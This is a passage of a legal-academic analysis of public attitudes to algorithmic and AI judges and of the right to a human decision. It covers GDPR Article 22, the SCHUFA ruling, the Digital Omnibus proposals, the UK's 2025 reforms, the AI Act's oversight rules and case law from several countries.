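Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) still found a gap in the experiments reported in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*. People rated AI judges lower than human judges on procedure and on interactional fairness, which usually means whether the decision-maker treats someone with dignity and respect. An interactional fairness rating bears more directly on whether people feel insulted than a general fairness rating does. When a human and an AI system decided together, the ratings were similar to those for a human alone.

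Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, report a similar result from two experiments with 7,651 participants. They again used sentencing, bail and arbitration cases, but added a human judge who saw an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. This closed the fairness gap completely among white and conservative participants, and partly among Black liberals. The researchers also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, and even minimal scrutiny was enough to have this effect, according to NJB's seminar announcement, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

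In an earlier experiment, Newman and colleagues asked 189 people about annual bonuses and found that letting staff adjust an algorithm's figures by up to 10% did little to make it seem fairer. Fairness ratings were higher when staff made the decision and could consult an algorithm. In four online studies of recruitment by Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, people playing job applicants also thought algorithm-driven hiring less fair than hiring by humans, whether or not the humans had an algorithm's help. These results are compatible with the newer ones if people care more about whether a human has the final say than about how carefully that person uses it.

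The experiments don't show a trend, because they used different stories, samples and questions. The smaller gap in the 2021 bail experiment (0.58 points, compared with Lee's 2.72 in 2016) is therefore not evidence that people had got used to algorithms. The earlier experiments tested reactions to the word "algorithm" rather than to a particular AI model, and someone who now talks to a chatbot every day may imagine something quite different from what Lee's participants did. Most of the detailed evidence is American. The British interviews didn't compare automated decisions with human ones, so they are little help in judging whether the preference is weaker outside the US.

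There is better evidence that the preference depends on the task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reaches the same conclusion about automated decisions. In the first robot-court experiment, however, the gap was 0.35 points for the camera refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing, and the differences between these gaps were small enough to be due to chance. The task may matter less once people hear that the machine is good at it.

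If so, the gap could shrink as people see machines perform well. Familiarity might also help. Participants in the study of promotions and layoffs rated decisions by the algorithm as much less typical than decisions by managers (38 versus 67 out of 100), and people who found a process typical tended to find it fair. Neither point shows that people would feel less insulted over time.

### What feelings prove

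Even a perfect measurement of how people feel about automated decisions would not settle whether those decisions violate their dignity. Suppose a lender has a secret policy of refusing everyone from one ethnic group, and sends each of them a kind, personal letter. They may feel well treated, but the lender has wronged them. Another applicant may feel insulted when the lender asks for proof of income, although it asks everyone and has a good reason to.

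If a judge glances at an algorithm's recommendation and approves it, Susienka would say that nobody has borne the moral weight of the decision, yet the finding about brief reviews suggests that most participants were satisfied. She can reply that the defendant is wronged whether or not anyone notices, and no survey could refute that. But then she could not easily cite people's dislike of robot judges as evidence for her view, because she would have to explain why their feelings are reliable about the robot and unreliable about the inattentive judge. Perhaps participants assumed that even a brief review meant the judge took the decision seriously, and would have objected if they had watched the review.

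This suggests giving more weight to feelings that people still have once they understand the facts well. The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges fail this test because they are "just computing" and cannot reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument. The robot-court participants thought a hearing before an algorithm made the procedure fairer, but they only read about it. People who had actually argued with a program might feel more or less respected than they expected.

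Feeling degraded by an automated decision can matter in practice even if the feeling is mistaken. People obey the law partly because they think it is fair, so a court that seems unfair may lose some of their cooperation. That gives governments a reason to care about appearances, but they could improve appearances by hiring someone to sign the algorithm's decisions, without changing how those decisions are made.

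Feelings can also help determine what counts as an insult. Refusing to shake hands is rude only where people understand it that way. If employees generally regard assessment by a machine as a sign of contempt, an employer who knows this and uses one without a good reason shows them too little recognition respect. Their complaint would be valid even if machine assessment were not wrong in itself. It would disappear if people stopped seeing machine assessment as contemptuous, as Huq expects our children to do, but Susienka's objection would remain.

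## The right to a human decision in European data protection law

European legislators restricted automated decisions long before anyone had measured how people felt about them. France did so in 1978, when hardly any organisation left a decision to a computer, and the EU extended the idea to all its member states in 1995. Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule now in force, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that seriously affect them. But its exceptions are so wide that a loan applicant may have only the right to ask a person to review a refusal.

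### A French database and a "flight from responsibility"

In the early 1970s the French government planned a project called SAFARI, which would connect its files on citizens by giving each person a single identifier. *Le Monde* revealed the plan in 1974, and the scandal led to the French data protection law of 6 January 1978.

SAFARI was a database that made no decisions, and the early German data protection laws had covered databases without mentioning automated decisions. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces how French law came to cover them. The government's 1976 bill banned completely automated decisions by courts and public authorities, and parliament extended the ban to private organisations. Under the final law, authorities and companies could not judge someone's behaviour solely on the basis of an automated profile, and courts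 could not rely on such a profile at all. A lender could have complied by having a loan officer read the score and then phone the applicant, but a judge could not have used a defendant's risk score even alongside other information. The French rule would therefore probably have excluded COMPAS even from the supporting role that the Wisconsin court allowed it.

The senator Jacques Thyraud, who reported on the bill in 1977, had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States. He accepted that human decisions were fallible but feared that automated ones would lose their "humane character". He also warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where somebody has to interpret the law. His warning is similar to Susienka's complaint that nobody bears the weight of an automated decision, although Thyraud was describing a future risk.

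The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, took up the idea in the early 1990s and at first proposed a ban without exceptions. It worried that powerful institutions would collect extensive profiles of people and make decisions based only on a person's "data shadow", leaving that person unable to influence the outcome. In 1992 it added that a human decision-maker might give a computer's results too much weight because they look objective. This is a good early description of automation bias, but a ban on *solely* automated decisions does little to stop people from deferring to the machine.

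Thyraud worried that officials would hide behind a computer, a problem that calls for a person to take the decision. The Commission was more concerned that applicants had no influence over the decision, and for that a chance to see the data and respond might be enough. The European Parliament leaned towards the Commission's view when it amended the draft. It accepted that some automated decisions might be necessary, but wanted people to be able to challenge the information and arguments used against them. Some governments doubted that the EU needed a rule on the subject. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive eventually gave people a right not to be subject to automated decisions that evaluated their personality or conduct, with exceptions where the law protected their interests.

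The same disagreement arose again when the EU replaced the directive. In 2014 the Parliament wanted to forbid significant decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated profiling, and to require a human assessment with an explanation. That would have covered a loan decision by an officer who read the file but relied mostly on the score. The final compromise of 2016 left out "predominantly". It also let people consent to automated decisions, an exception the Commission had ruled out in the 1990s.

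### Dignity and the American alternative

Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, attributes the rule to differences in how Europe and the United States have thought about computers. Jones argues that European law gave people a right to a human in the loop to protect their dignity, while American law encouraged full automation because computers seemed fair and objective. Someone who mainly fears a prejudiced clerk will favour automation. Coglianese's case for automated government belongs to this American tradition, and Thyraud's warning belongs to the European one.

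The contrast holds up reasonably well, but dignity cannot be the whole explanation. The drafting documents that Djeffal quotes focus more on responsibility and influence. If a solely automated refusal violated dignity in the German sense, no contract or statute could make it lawful, but under Article 22 either can. The article's drafters must have thought such decisions were dangerous, but not always degrading.

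American law has also changed since Jones wrote. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decisions in 2025, and that companies must comply with the main duties from January 2027.

### Article 22 applied to the loan

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained these conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency in the case.

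An instant loan refusal by a lender's software is a decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the CJEU reads the term broadly enough to include any act that significantly affects someone.

The refusal is also solely automated, unless an employee did more than confirm it. Most disputes are about how much more the employee must do. Djeffal reports that some commentators ask whether the employee was competent and had any actual influence. Others think that whoever formally takes the decision is accountable for it, however little they did.

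Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has legal effects because it changes what someone is entitled to. Refusing a loan usually does not, since nobody is entitled to one. But such a refusal counts as "similarly significant", and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The preamble consists of numbered "recitals", which help courts interpret the articles but are not binding.

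It is less clear whether a loan approval counts. Some commentators think that only harmful decisions are significant, while others see no such limit in the text. If approvals do count, the lender needs a legal ground for automating them too, which might benefit a borrower who was given a loan they could never repay.

If a refusal meets all three conditions, the lender may not issue it unless an exception applies. The CJEU held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, although the words "right not to be subject to" might suggest that the applicant has to object first. Djeffal had explained that if the rule depended on objections, many organisations would ignore it and hope that nobody complained.

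The lender can automate the refusal only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant has given explicit consent.

Under the GDPR, consent to an automated decision must be freely given. An applicant who must either consent or give up on the loan has little choice. A lender that relies on consent should therefore have another way to handle applicants who refuse, which will normally involve a person.

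Most lenders would rather rely on the contract exception, whose scope depends on the meaning of "necessary". The exception would almost never apply if the word meant that no human could have made the decision, because people granted and refused loans for centuries without computers. But if it meant only that the lender needs some decision before it can sign a contract, the exception would cover every loan and leave the prohibition with almost no effect.

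A sensible reading of "necessary" lies somewhere in between. Suppose it costs £15 to check an application by hand. A lender that earns £10 on a repaid loan could not offer such loans without automation, so automation is necessary in practice. A bank that earns several thousand pounds on a mortgage can afford the £15. On this reading, the law would allow software to refuse the small loan but not the mortgage, where a refusal is more serious. The EU's data protection authorities took a similar line in their 2017 guidelines, under which the test is whether a less intrusive method would work as well.

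A national law that authorises automated decisions, such as loan refusals, must also contain safeguards. According to the CJEU, these must include accurate statistical methods, steps to correct errors and prevent discrimination, and at least the same rights for the applicant as under the other two exceptions.

A further rule allows automated decisions to use sensitive data, such as data about someone's health, ethnicity or religion, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. If the lender's software reads bank statements and lowers an applicant's score because of payments to a cancer clinic, the lender cannot rely on the contract exception.

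### What the applicant gets

A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant obtain "human intervention", give their point of view and contest the decision. This is the part of Article 22 that most applicants would use. It comes close to what Kaminski and Urban want, but it is a broad standard with none of the detail of the American credit card law. Article 22 sets no deadline, does not suspend the refusal during the review, and does not specify what the human must review. A defender of Susienka's view would also notice that the software decides first, and a person considers the applicant only if the applicant asks.

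Djeffal thinks the article requires more than this list. It requires "suitable measures" to protect people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests, and Djeffal reads this as a duty to design the whole system around those rights. Before installing the software, a lender would have to ask who might suffer from the software's mistakes and how to prevent them. This is attractive because it would help applicants who never complain. But the lender would decide, at least at first, which measures are suitable, and an applicant would find it hard to prove that the lender had chosen badly.

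If no exception applies, reviewing a decision afterwards is not enough. In 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 after investigating complaints from 171 French drivers. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently remove those whose ratings stayed low. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform people. The practices dated from 2018 to 2022, so a driver who lost their income in the first year waited about eight years for the ruling. Uber has said it will appeal.

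### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

In the loan example so far, the lender calculates the score itself. Many lenders instead buy scores from a credit agency. The agency can then say that it only supplies information, and the lender can say that it only follows the score.

OQ, the woman who brought the German case, had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but it would not reveal which factors it had used or how much each counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question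 to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from the agency, which had not decided anything, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

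The judgment does not set a percentage for "strongly". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score would surely meet that standard, and one that interviews all 100 and lends to 40 probably would not. It is unclear whether a bank that refuses 80 would meet it.

If a loan officer reads each file carefully but still agrees with the agency nearly every time, the agency's score could still be an automated decision, even though the bank's refusal would be a human one. This makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process.

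The ruling is less helpful when the applicant wants a different result. OQ can ask someone at the agency to reconsider her score, but the bank decides whether to give her a loan, and Article 22 does not oblige it to reconsider if its officer made the refusal. The agency can correct its record of a debt that she has already repaid. It has less reason to consider why she fell into debt, since its job is to score everyone by the same method.

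The agency also needs an exception, but it has no contract with the applicant. The applicant's contract with the bank may be enough, because Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", meaning an organisation that decides how to use personal data. Otherwise the agency has to rely on consent or on a national law. Germany's statute on scoring regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this was enough, and the CJEU left that court to check.

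Lenders can still judge people by statistics about others. The CJEU describes SCHUFA's method as assigning a person to a group with similar characteristics and assuming that the person will behave as the group did. Susienka objects to this practice, but Article 22 permits it if an exception applies or a human takes a real part in the decision.

### Explanations and trade secrets

Other articles of the GDPR require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. SCHUFA thought a general description was enough. The CJEU took a stricter view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which tied explanations to the ability to contest a decision.

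A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract that would have cost about €10 a month, because Dun & Bradstreet's automated check found that she was not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The agency could tell her how much different data would have changed the result, but a complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it.

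The loan applicant whose file still includes a car loan they paid off last year might find it useful to learn that removing it would lower their estimated risk from 60% to 48%. They would then know that the mistake was worth correcting, because it had put them over the threshold. If removing it would lower the risk only to 58%, they could leave the mistake uncorrected or look for something else in the file.

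According to Rijo, an agency that wants to keep something secret must now submit it to the competent authority or a court instead of refusing to answer. The authority or court weighs the secret against the applicant's right to know, and may still side with the agency. Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant, never got such a review of the secrecy around his COMPAS score. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

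Explanations can also defeat the purpose of a system. Djeffal gives the example of software that selects tax returns for closer inspection. If people learned what had made them look suspicious, the dishonest ones would know what to hide, so German tax law requires the criteria to be kept secret. Djeffal suggests that independent oversight may protect taxpayers better in such a case. The argument is much weaker for credit, because an applicant who learns that fewer debts would improve their score can exploit that knowledge mainly by actually paying off debts.

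The phone contract also raises the question of how small a refusal can be and still count as significant. Being refused a €10 contract is a nuisance, but it is hard to find work or open a bank account without a phone. Another Austrian reference to the CJEU, reported in November 2025, concerns credit checks by retailers. A shop that refuses to let a customer pay next month but accepts payment today does less harm than the bank or the phone company did.

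### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would have rewritten Article 22 to say that a decision *may* be based solely on automated processing, but only in the three existing cases. It would also have settled the argument about necessity by allowing a lender to rely on the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by a machine.

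AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, criticised the proposal for making automated decisions easier when existing law contains a general ban. The new opening words matter less than they seem to, because a rule that allows something only in three cases still prohibits it in all others. The clause about necessity would have changed more, because it would have let a bank automate its mortgage refusals without showing that it could not afford the £15.

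The Parliament and the Council of the EU must both agree to the amendments, and governments in the Council were unenthusiastic. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council compromise that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22.

A later draft dated 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions but moved the point about necessity into a recital. Under that recital, the lender is not prevented from automating a decision just because a human could also make it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the lender should choose the least intrusive.

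Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, supports loosening the rule and regrets that the "most useful clarification" survived only in a recital. The loss may be smaller than he thinks, because in SCHUFA the CJEU used a recital both to show that "decision" has a broad meaning and to work out which safeguards a national law must contain. If judges treated the new recital the same way, lenders would get most of what the Commission had offered them. Barczentewicz also objects that the draft asks the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, to set criteria for decisions under Article 22. The board's predecessor wrote the 2017 guidelines, so the board may well read the exception narrowly.

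The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The wording on Article 22 may have changed since May, but White's summary, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers only personal data, AI training and cookies, not automated decisions. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Negotiations cannot start until the Parliament also has a position. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that it had none in late October, and Rudl expects one in February 2027. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat and one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the package, has been openly sceptical of it. The 2016 version of Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree.

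### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now take significant decisions by solely automated means if they provide safeguards, although stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

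| | General rule | Does it matter that a person could have decided? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in force | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Possibly, under the contract exception |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Allowed only in the same three cases | No |
| Council draft, May 2026 | Prohibited, with three exceptions | No, according to a recital |
| UK, since February 2026 | Allowed with safeguards, unless it uses sensitive data | No |

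In all four versions, an applicant refused by a lender's software can ask for a person to reconsider. The British change therefore makes less difference to an ordinary loan than the word "reversed" suggests, because lenders in Paris and London may both refuse immediately and offer a review afterwards.

The difference is greater where no exception clearly applies. A credit agency that has no contract with the person it scores needs a special justification in Germany but not in Britain, where the courts also do not have to follow SCHUFA. The starting point also matters in unclear cases. An EU lender that cannot show that automation was necessary has broken the law even if its review procedure is excellent, whereas a British lender breaks the law only if its safeguards are inadequate.

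Britain has more or less adopted the view that people are owed a chance to contest a decision, whether a person or software made it initially. The quality of the reviews determines whether applicants lose out under this approach. If the reviewer simply confirms the software's score, a British applicant gains nothing from the safeguards, while an EU applicant can at least argue that the software should not have made the decision at all.

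### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as products. It bans a few uses of AI, including some forms of face recognition, and sets demanding rules for systems it calls high-risk. These include most software that assesses creditworthiness, as well as systems used in recruitment, public benefits and the courts.

Article 14 requires the makers of such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore, override or stop the system when necessary. A lender using the system must give this job to someone with the training and authority to do it. But Article 14 does not give the loan applicant a right to that person's attention, so one employee could oversee a system that refuses 5,000 people a week and step in only when the figures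 looked odd.

Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system has the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, it applies even if a human made the decision, as when a loan officer reads the score, phones the applicant and then refuses the loan.

Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the Council approved a separate set of amendments on 29 June 2026. These postponed the obligations for the listed high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Article 14 is among the postponed rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter, whose original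 starting date was August 2026, but it depends on the classification of high-risk systems, which the EU has also postponed. An applicant would therefore find it difficult to use Article 86 before December 2027.

Even then, Article 86 will only give the applicant an explanation. If the loan officer says that the score counted heavily because of the old car loan, the applicant can use the GDPR to have the record corrected, but the AI Act does not oblige the lender to decide again. Article 22 gives a right to human intervention only to people whom a machine refused, so it does not oblige the lender to decide again either, unless the officer's part in the refusal was a token one.

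## Constitutional and human-rights grounds for a human decision

Article 22 is ordinary legislation, which the EU's Parliament and Council can rewrite, and it protects few people outside Europe. A constitution or a human-rights treaty would be a more secure basis for a right to a human decision. Courts in several countries have ruled on automated decisions by public authorities under broader principles of public law, and most have required officials to be able to explain and check what their software does. They have rarely held that a person must make the decision, and they have hardly relied on dignity.

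### The GDPR as a constitutional text

Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, argue that the GDPR plays a "para-constitutional" role. It has no higher status than other EU legislation, but it applies constitutional values to private companies as well as states. They think Article 22 protects human dignity and the right to contest a decision is a form of due process. They link the duty to explain a decision's logic to the rule of law, because a company that has to explain its criteria cannot simply act as it pleases.

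Their argument from dignity is that people are too complex and unpredictable for any machine to understand completely. Even if a machine understood human nature "at 99.9%", they write, Article 22 would protect the remaining 0.1%. But a human loan officer understands far less than 99.9% of an applicant's life, so incomplete understanding cannot be what makes the machine's decision degrading.

Celeste and De Gregorio also ask how a rule that protects dignity can have exceptions. They answer that when a machine lawfully refuses an application, the applicant can still demand human intervention and so "re-humanise" the decision. This answer works if the wrong is being unable to reach a person. But if the automated refusal is itself degrading, an applicant who never asks for a review has still been degraded, and the exceptions remain hard to justify.

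They take their motto from the constitution of Bremen, a German city-state, and describe it as a pioneer in this field. In the official text, the Bremische Bürgerschaft's *Landesverfassung der Freien Hansestadt Bremen* (2018), Article 12 does open with the sentence they quote, which declares that the human being stands higher than technology and the machine. However, the article does not grant a right to a human decision. Its second paragraph allows the legislature to supervise, restrict or ban the use of inventions to protect human personality and life in society. The remaining paragraphs deal with personal data, including the right to see one's own files. The Bremen parliament could cite Article 12 to ban automated benefit refusals, but a claimant could not easily use it to overturn one.

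The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects dignity and personal data but does not mention automated decisions. If the EU weakened Article 22 of the GDPR, a refused applicant would have to persuade the CJEU that the Charter implicitly required the old version.

### Self-learning algorithms in France

In 2018 the French parliament passed a law allowing public authorities to make individual decisions solely by algorithm. A group of senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which can review statutes before they come into force. The senators argued that officials would give up their power to assess individual situations. They also objected that "self-learning" algorithms could revise the rules they applied, and the administration would then no longer know the basis of its decisions.

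The Council upheld the law in its decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. It reasoned that the law only let officials apply rules and criteria that they had defined in advance, and it relied on several safeguards:

- The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and, if they ask, explain its main features. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis for a decision.
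- People must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not rely exclusively on the algorithm when it decides the appeal.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

The Council added that the authority must have enough control over the algorithm to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. An authority therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

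This last limit may not cover every model that learns from data. Suppose a housing office trains a model on old files, tests it in January and uses it unchanged for the rest of the year. The office has arguably kept control, because the model does not revise its rules while in use. A model that updated itself every night without anyone's approval would be unlawful as the sole decision-maker. The duty to explain is the more serious obstacle for the unchanged model, because the office might be unable to say intelligibly why a neural network ranked one family below another.

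The senators had relied on the guarantee of rights in the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man and on the article of the constitution that gives the prime minister the power to make regulations. Their constitutional complaint was mainly about legality, because software that wrote its own rules would be using the prime minister's power. The Council did not find that citizens have a right to have a human make the initial decision. But it treated the appeal as one of the safeguards that made the law acceptable, so a law that left appeals entirely to the same algorithm would risk being struck down.

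### The Italian teachers

Italy's education ministry used software to assign teachers to posts under a 2015 school reform. It moved some teachers to distant provinces even though the provinces they had asked for had vacancies. The software was simple and followed if-then rules that fully determined its behaviour in advance, according to Galetta and Pinotti (2023) in *Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration*.

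The administrative court for Lazio, the region around Rome, sided with the teachers and was hostile to leaving such decisions to software. Nicotra and Varone (2019) quote an objection to handing the procedure to a "wholly impersonal" mechanism that cannot evaluate individual cases. No other court discussed here came closer to the complaint about depersonalisation.

The Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), Italy's highest administrative court, took a much friendlier view of automation in what MediaLaws calls a "U-turn". In *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472*, the judges wrote that the ministry's use of software for such a standardised task should be encouraged because it saved time and prevented careless or malicious officials from interfering. They also saw no reason in principle to exclude software from discretionary decisions, and they thought the subject should be discussed unemotionally,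 without references to Orwell.

They then set out three principles. People must be able to find out about an automated decision and understand its logic. The algorithm must not discriminate. It must also not be the sole decision-maker, so a person must be involved who can check, confirm or overturn the result.

The judges derived this "principle of non-exclusivity" from Article 22 of the GDPR, although it sounds like a constitutional right to a human decision. They did not discuss the article's exceptions for contracts, consent and national laws. They also described it as a principle of global importance because it had appeared in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court had limited how judges could use COMPAS. Without the GDPR, the principle would have a much weaker legal basis.

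The teachers won instead because nobody could work out how the software had allocated the posts, and the ministry had assumed that the software's results were lawful. The judges treated this as a failure to justify the decision. They gave no weight to the software makers' wish for confidentiality, because a company that supplies tools for exercising public power must accept the transparency that comes with it.

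The judgment contains an argument for human involvement that would still hold if Article 22 were repealed. A statute gives a power to a particular authority, so that authority must be able to check the software's results and take responsibility for them. This addresses Thyraud's worry about a "flight from responsibility". It does not necessarily entitle each teacher to have an official consider their case, since the ministry might be able to take responsibility for the whole allocation after testing the software and examining a sample of transfers.

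Later Italian rulings have continued to emphasize human control. In a 2022 judgment, the administrative court for Campania accepted the use of algorithms but insisted that people control the procedure (Sforna 2023, *Le garanzie di conoscibilità degli algoritmi*). In a 2025 ruling, the Council of State distinguished algorithmic decisions from software that merely supports decisions "strictly entrusted" to humans. It regarded the use of such supporting software as traditional administration with a computer's help (quoted in Benelli 2025, *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza*). An authority could exploit this distinction by calling its software "support" even though officials always follow it. To prevent that, Italian courts would have to examine what officials actually do, as the CJEU did with the banks in SCHUFA.

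### Welfare fraud in the Netherlands

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for fraud involving benefits, taxes and employment. It combined records from different public bodies, such as those on people's work, housing, debts and benefits, and flagged people who seemed to deserve investigation. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. A coalition of civil rights groups, together with a trade union and two well-known writers, sued the state.

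On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court held that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was an important and legitimate aim. But the state would not reveal the risk model or the indicators it used, and it did not automatically inform the people it had flagged. Neither those people nor the court could check whether the system was, for instance, treating low income or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. The court concluded that the law did not strike a fair balance between its benefits and its intrusion into private life.

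A right to a human decision would not have protected people from SyRI, because a flag only led to an investigation and an official still had to decide whether to stop anyone's benefits. The court found that the flag itself significantly affected a person's private life, and it left open whether the flag counted as an automated decision under Article 22. Because the judgment rests on proportionality, a more transparent system that used less data might have passed, whereas a ban based on dignity would have ruled out that system too.

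### The Australian letter that was not a decision

In Australia, a court's requirement that a decision involve human thought worked against a taxpayer, Joseph Pintarich. He owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the office to cancel in November 2014. After speaking to both men, an official typed details into a template, and the computer produced a letter that the official did not read before it went out. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January, a sum it described as "inclusive of" interest. Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. In May 2016 the office decided that he still had to pay most of the interest.

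In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich argued before the Federal Court of Australia that the tax office had already cancelled the interest and could not decide the matter again. The judges all agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt, but he lost by two votes to one. Huggins (2018) explains in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* that the majority held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Nobody at the tax office had reached the conclusion expressed in the letter, and the official wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much interest.

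Justice Kerr dissented, pointing out that people can decide without conscious thought and that a decision does not always match what its author intended. He also wrote that complex decisions made without human mental processes were "for better or worse, rapidly becoming unexceptional". The majority thought such cases would be rare. Huggins doubts this, citing a 2017 count of 29 legal provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that authorised computers to decide on an official's behalf. Those provisions would presumably make the computer's output count as the official's decision, but no such provision covered Pintarich's letter. The High Court declined to hear his appeal.

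The case concerned the meaning of "decision" in administrative law, not dignity or human rights. But it shows why it matters who can invoke the requirement for a human decision. A claimant may want a court to disregard a computer's wrongful refusal because no person considered the claim, but the authority will want the same when the computer wrongly accepts one. If a right to a human decision is meant to protect people, it should belong to the person affected, who could then waive it and hold the authority to the letter it sent.

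### Judges who use language models

The legal argument for a human decision is strongest in court. The European Convention guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal". It does not state that the tribunal's members must be human, but its drafters in 1950 almost certainly assumed they would be. The Bremen constitution is more explicit about arrests. The police must bring an arrested person before a judge by the next day, and the judge must question the person and then decide whether to release them. This clause is more useful to a prisoner who wants a human decision than the general statement about machines in Article 12.

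Few judges have tried to hand a whole case to software, but some have used chatbots to help write their judgments. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, quoted answers from ChatGPT in a ruling about whether a health insurer had to cover an autistic child's treatment without extra charges. In judgment T-323 of 2024, the Colombian Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had made and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot. But it ruled that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning, and that judges must be open about how they use it and check its output.

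By contrast, in October 2025 an appeal court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, annulled a robbery conviction because the judge had left in his judgment a chatbot's line offering a rewritten passage ready to copy and paste. The defendant had a right to the reasoning of the judge appointed to try him, and the appeal court could not tell how much of the reasoning in the judgment was the judge's own.

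These two rulings come closest to requiring a human decision, based on the right to a judge and the judge's duty to give reasons. Both courts in effect required the judge to reason through the case personally, which is close to what Susienka wants and to what Justice Kiefel required of the minister in *Tickner*. The Argentine judge could not have met this requirement by showing that the chatbot's passage was correct. The requirement is hard to enforce when a judge takes more care to delete the chatbot's remarks.

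It also does not extend easily to loan applicants, who have no constitutional right to a loan officer. A constitution gives people a right to a judge because a court can imprison them and makes the final decisions about their other rights.

One likely reason the courts have made so little use of dignity is that they did not need it. A court that can overturn a decision because nobody can explain it does not have to settle the much more controversial question of whether automation is degrading. Narrower grounds also leave governments free to repair their systems. The German rulings on police data rely on the right to informational self-determination, which derives partly from dignity, but they allow the state to justify proportionate intrusions.

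### Shany's case for a new human right

The international lawyer Yuval Shany thinks that existing human rights do not quite cover the demand for a human decision. In *From digital rights to international human rights*, he finds this demand harder to connect to privacy or due process than other digital rights are, and concludes that it would have to be a new right.

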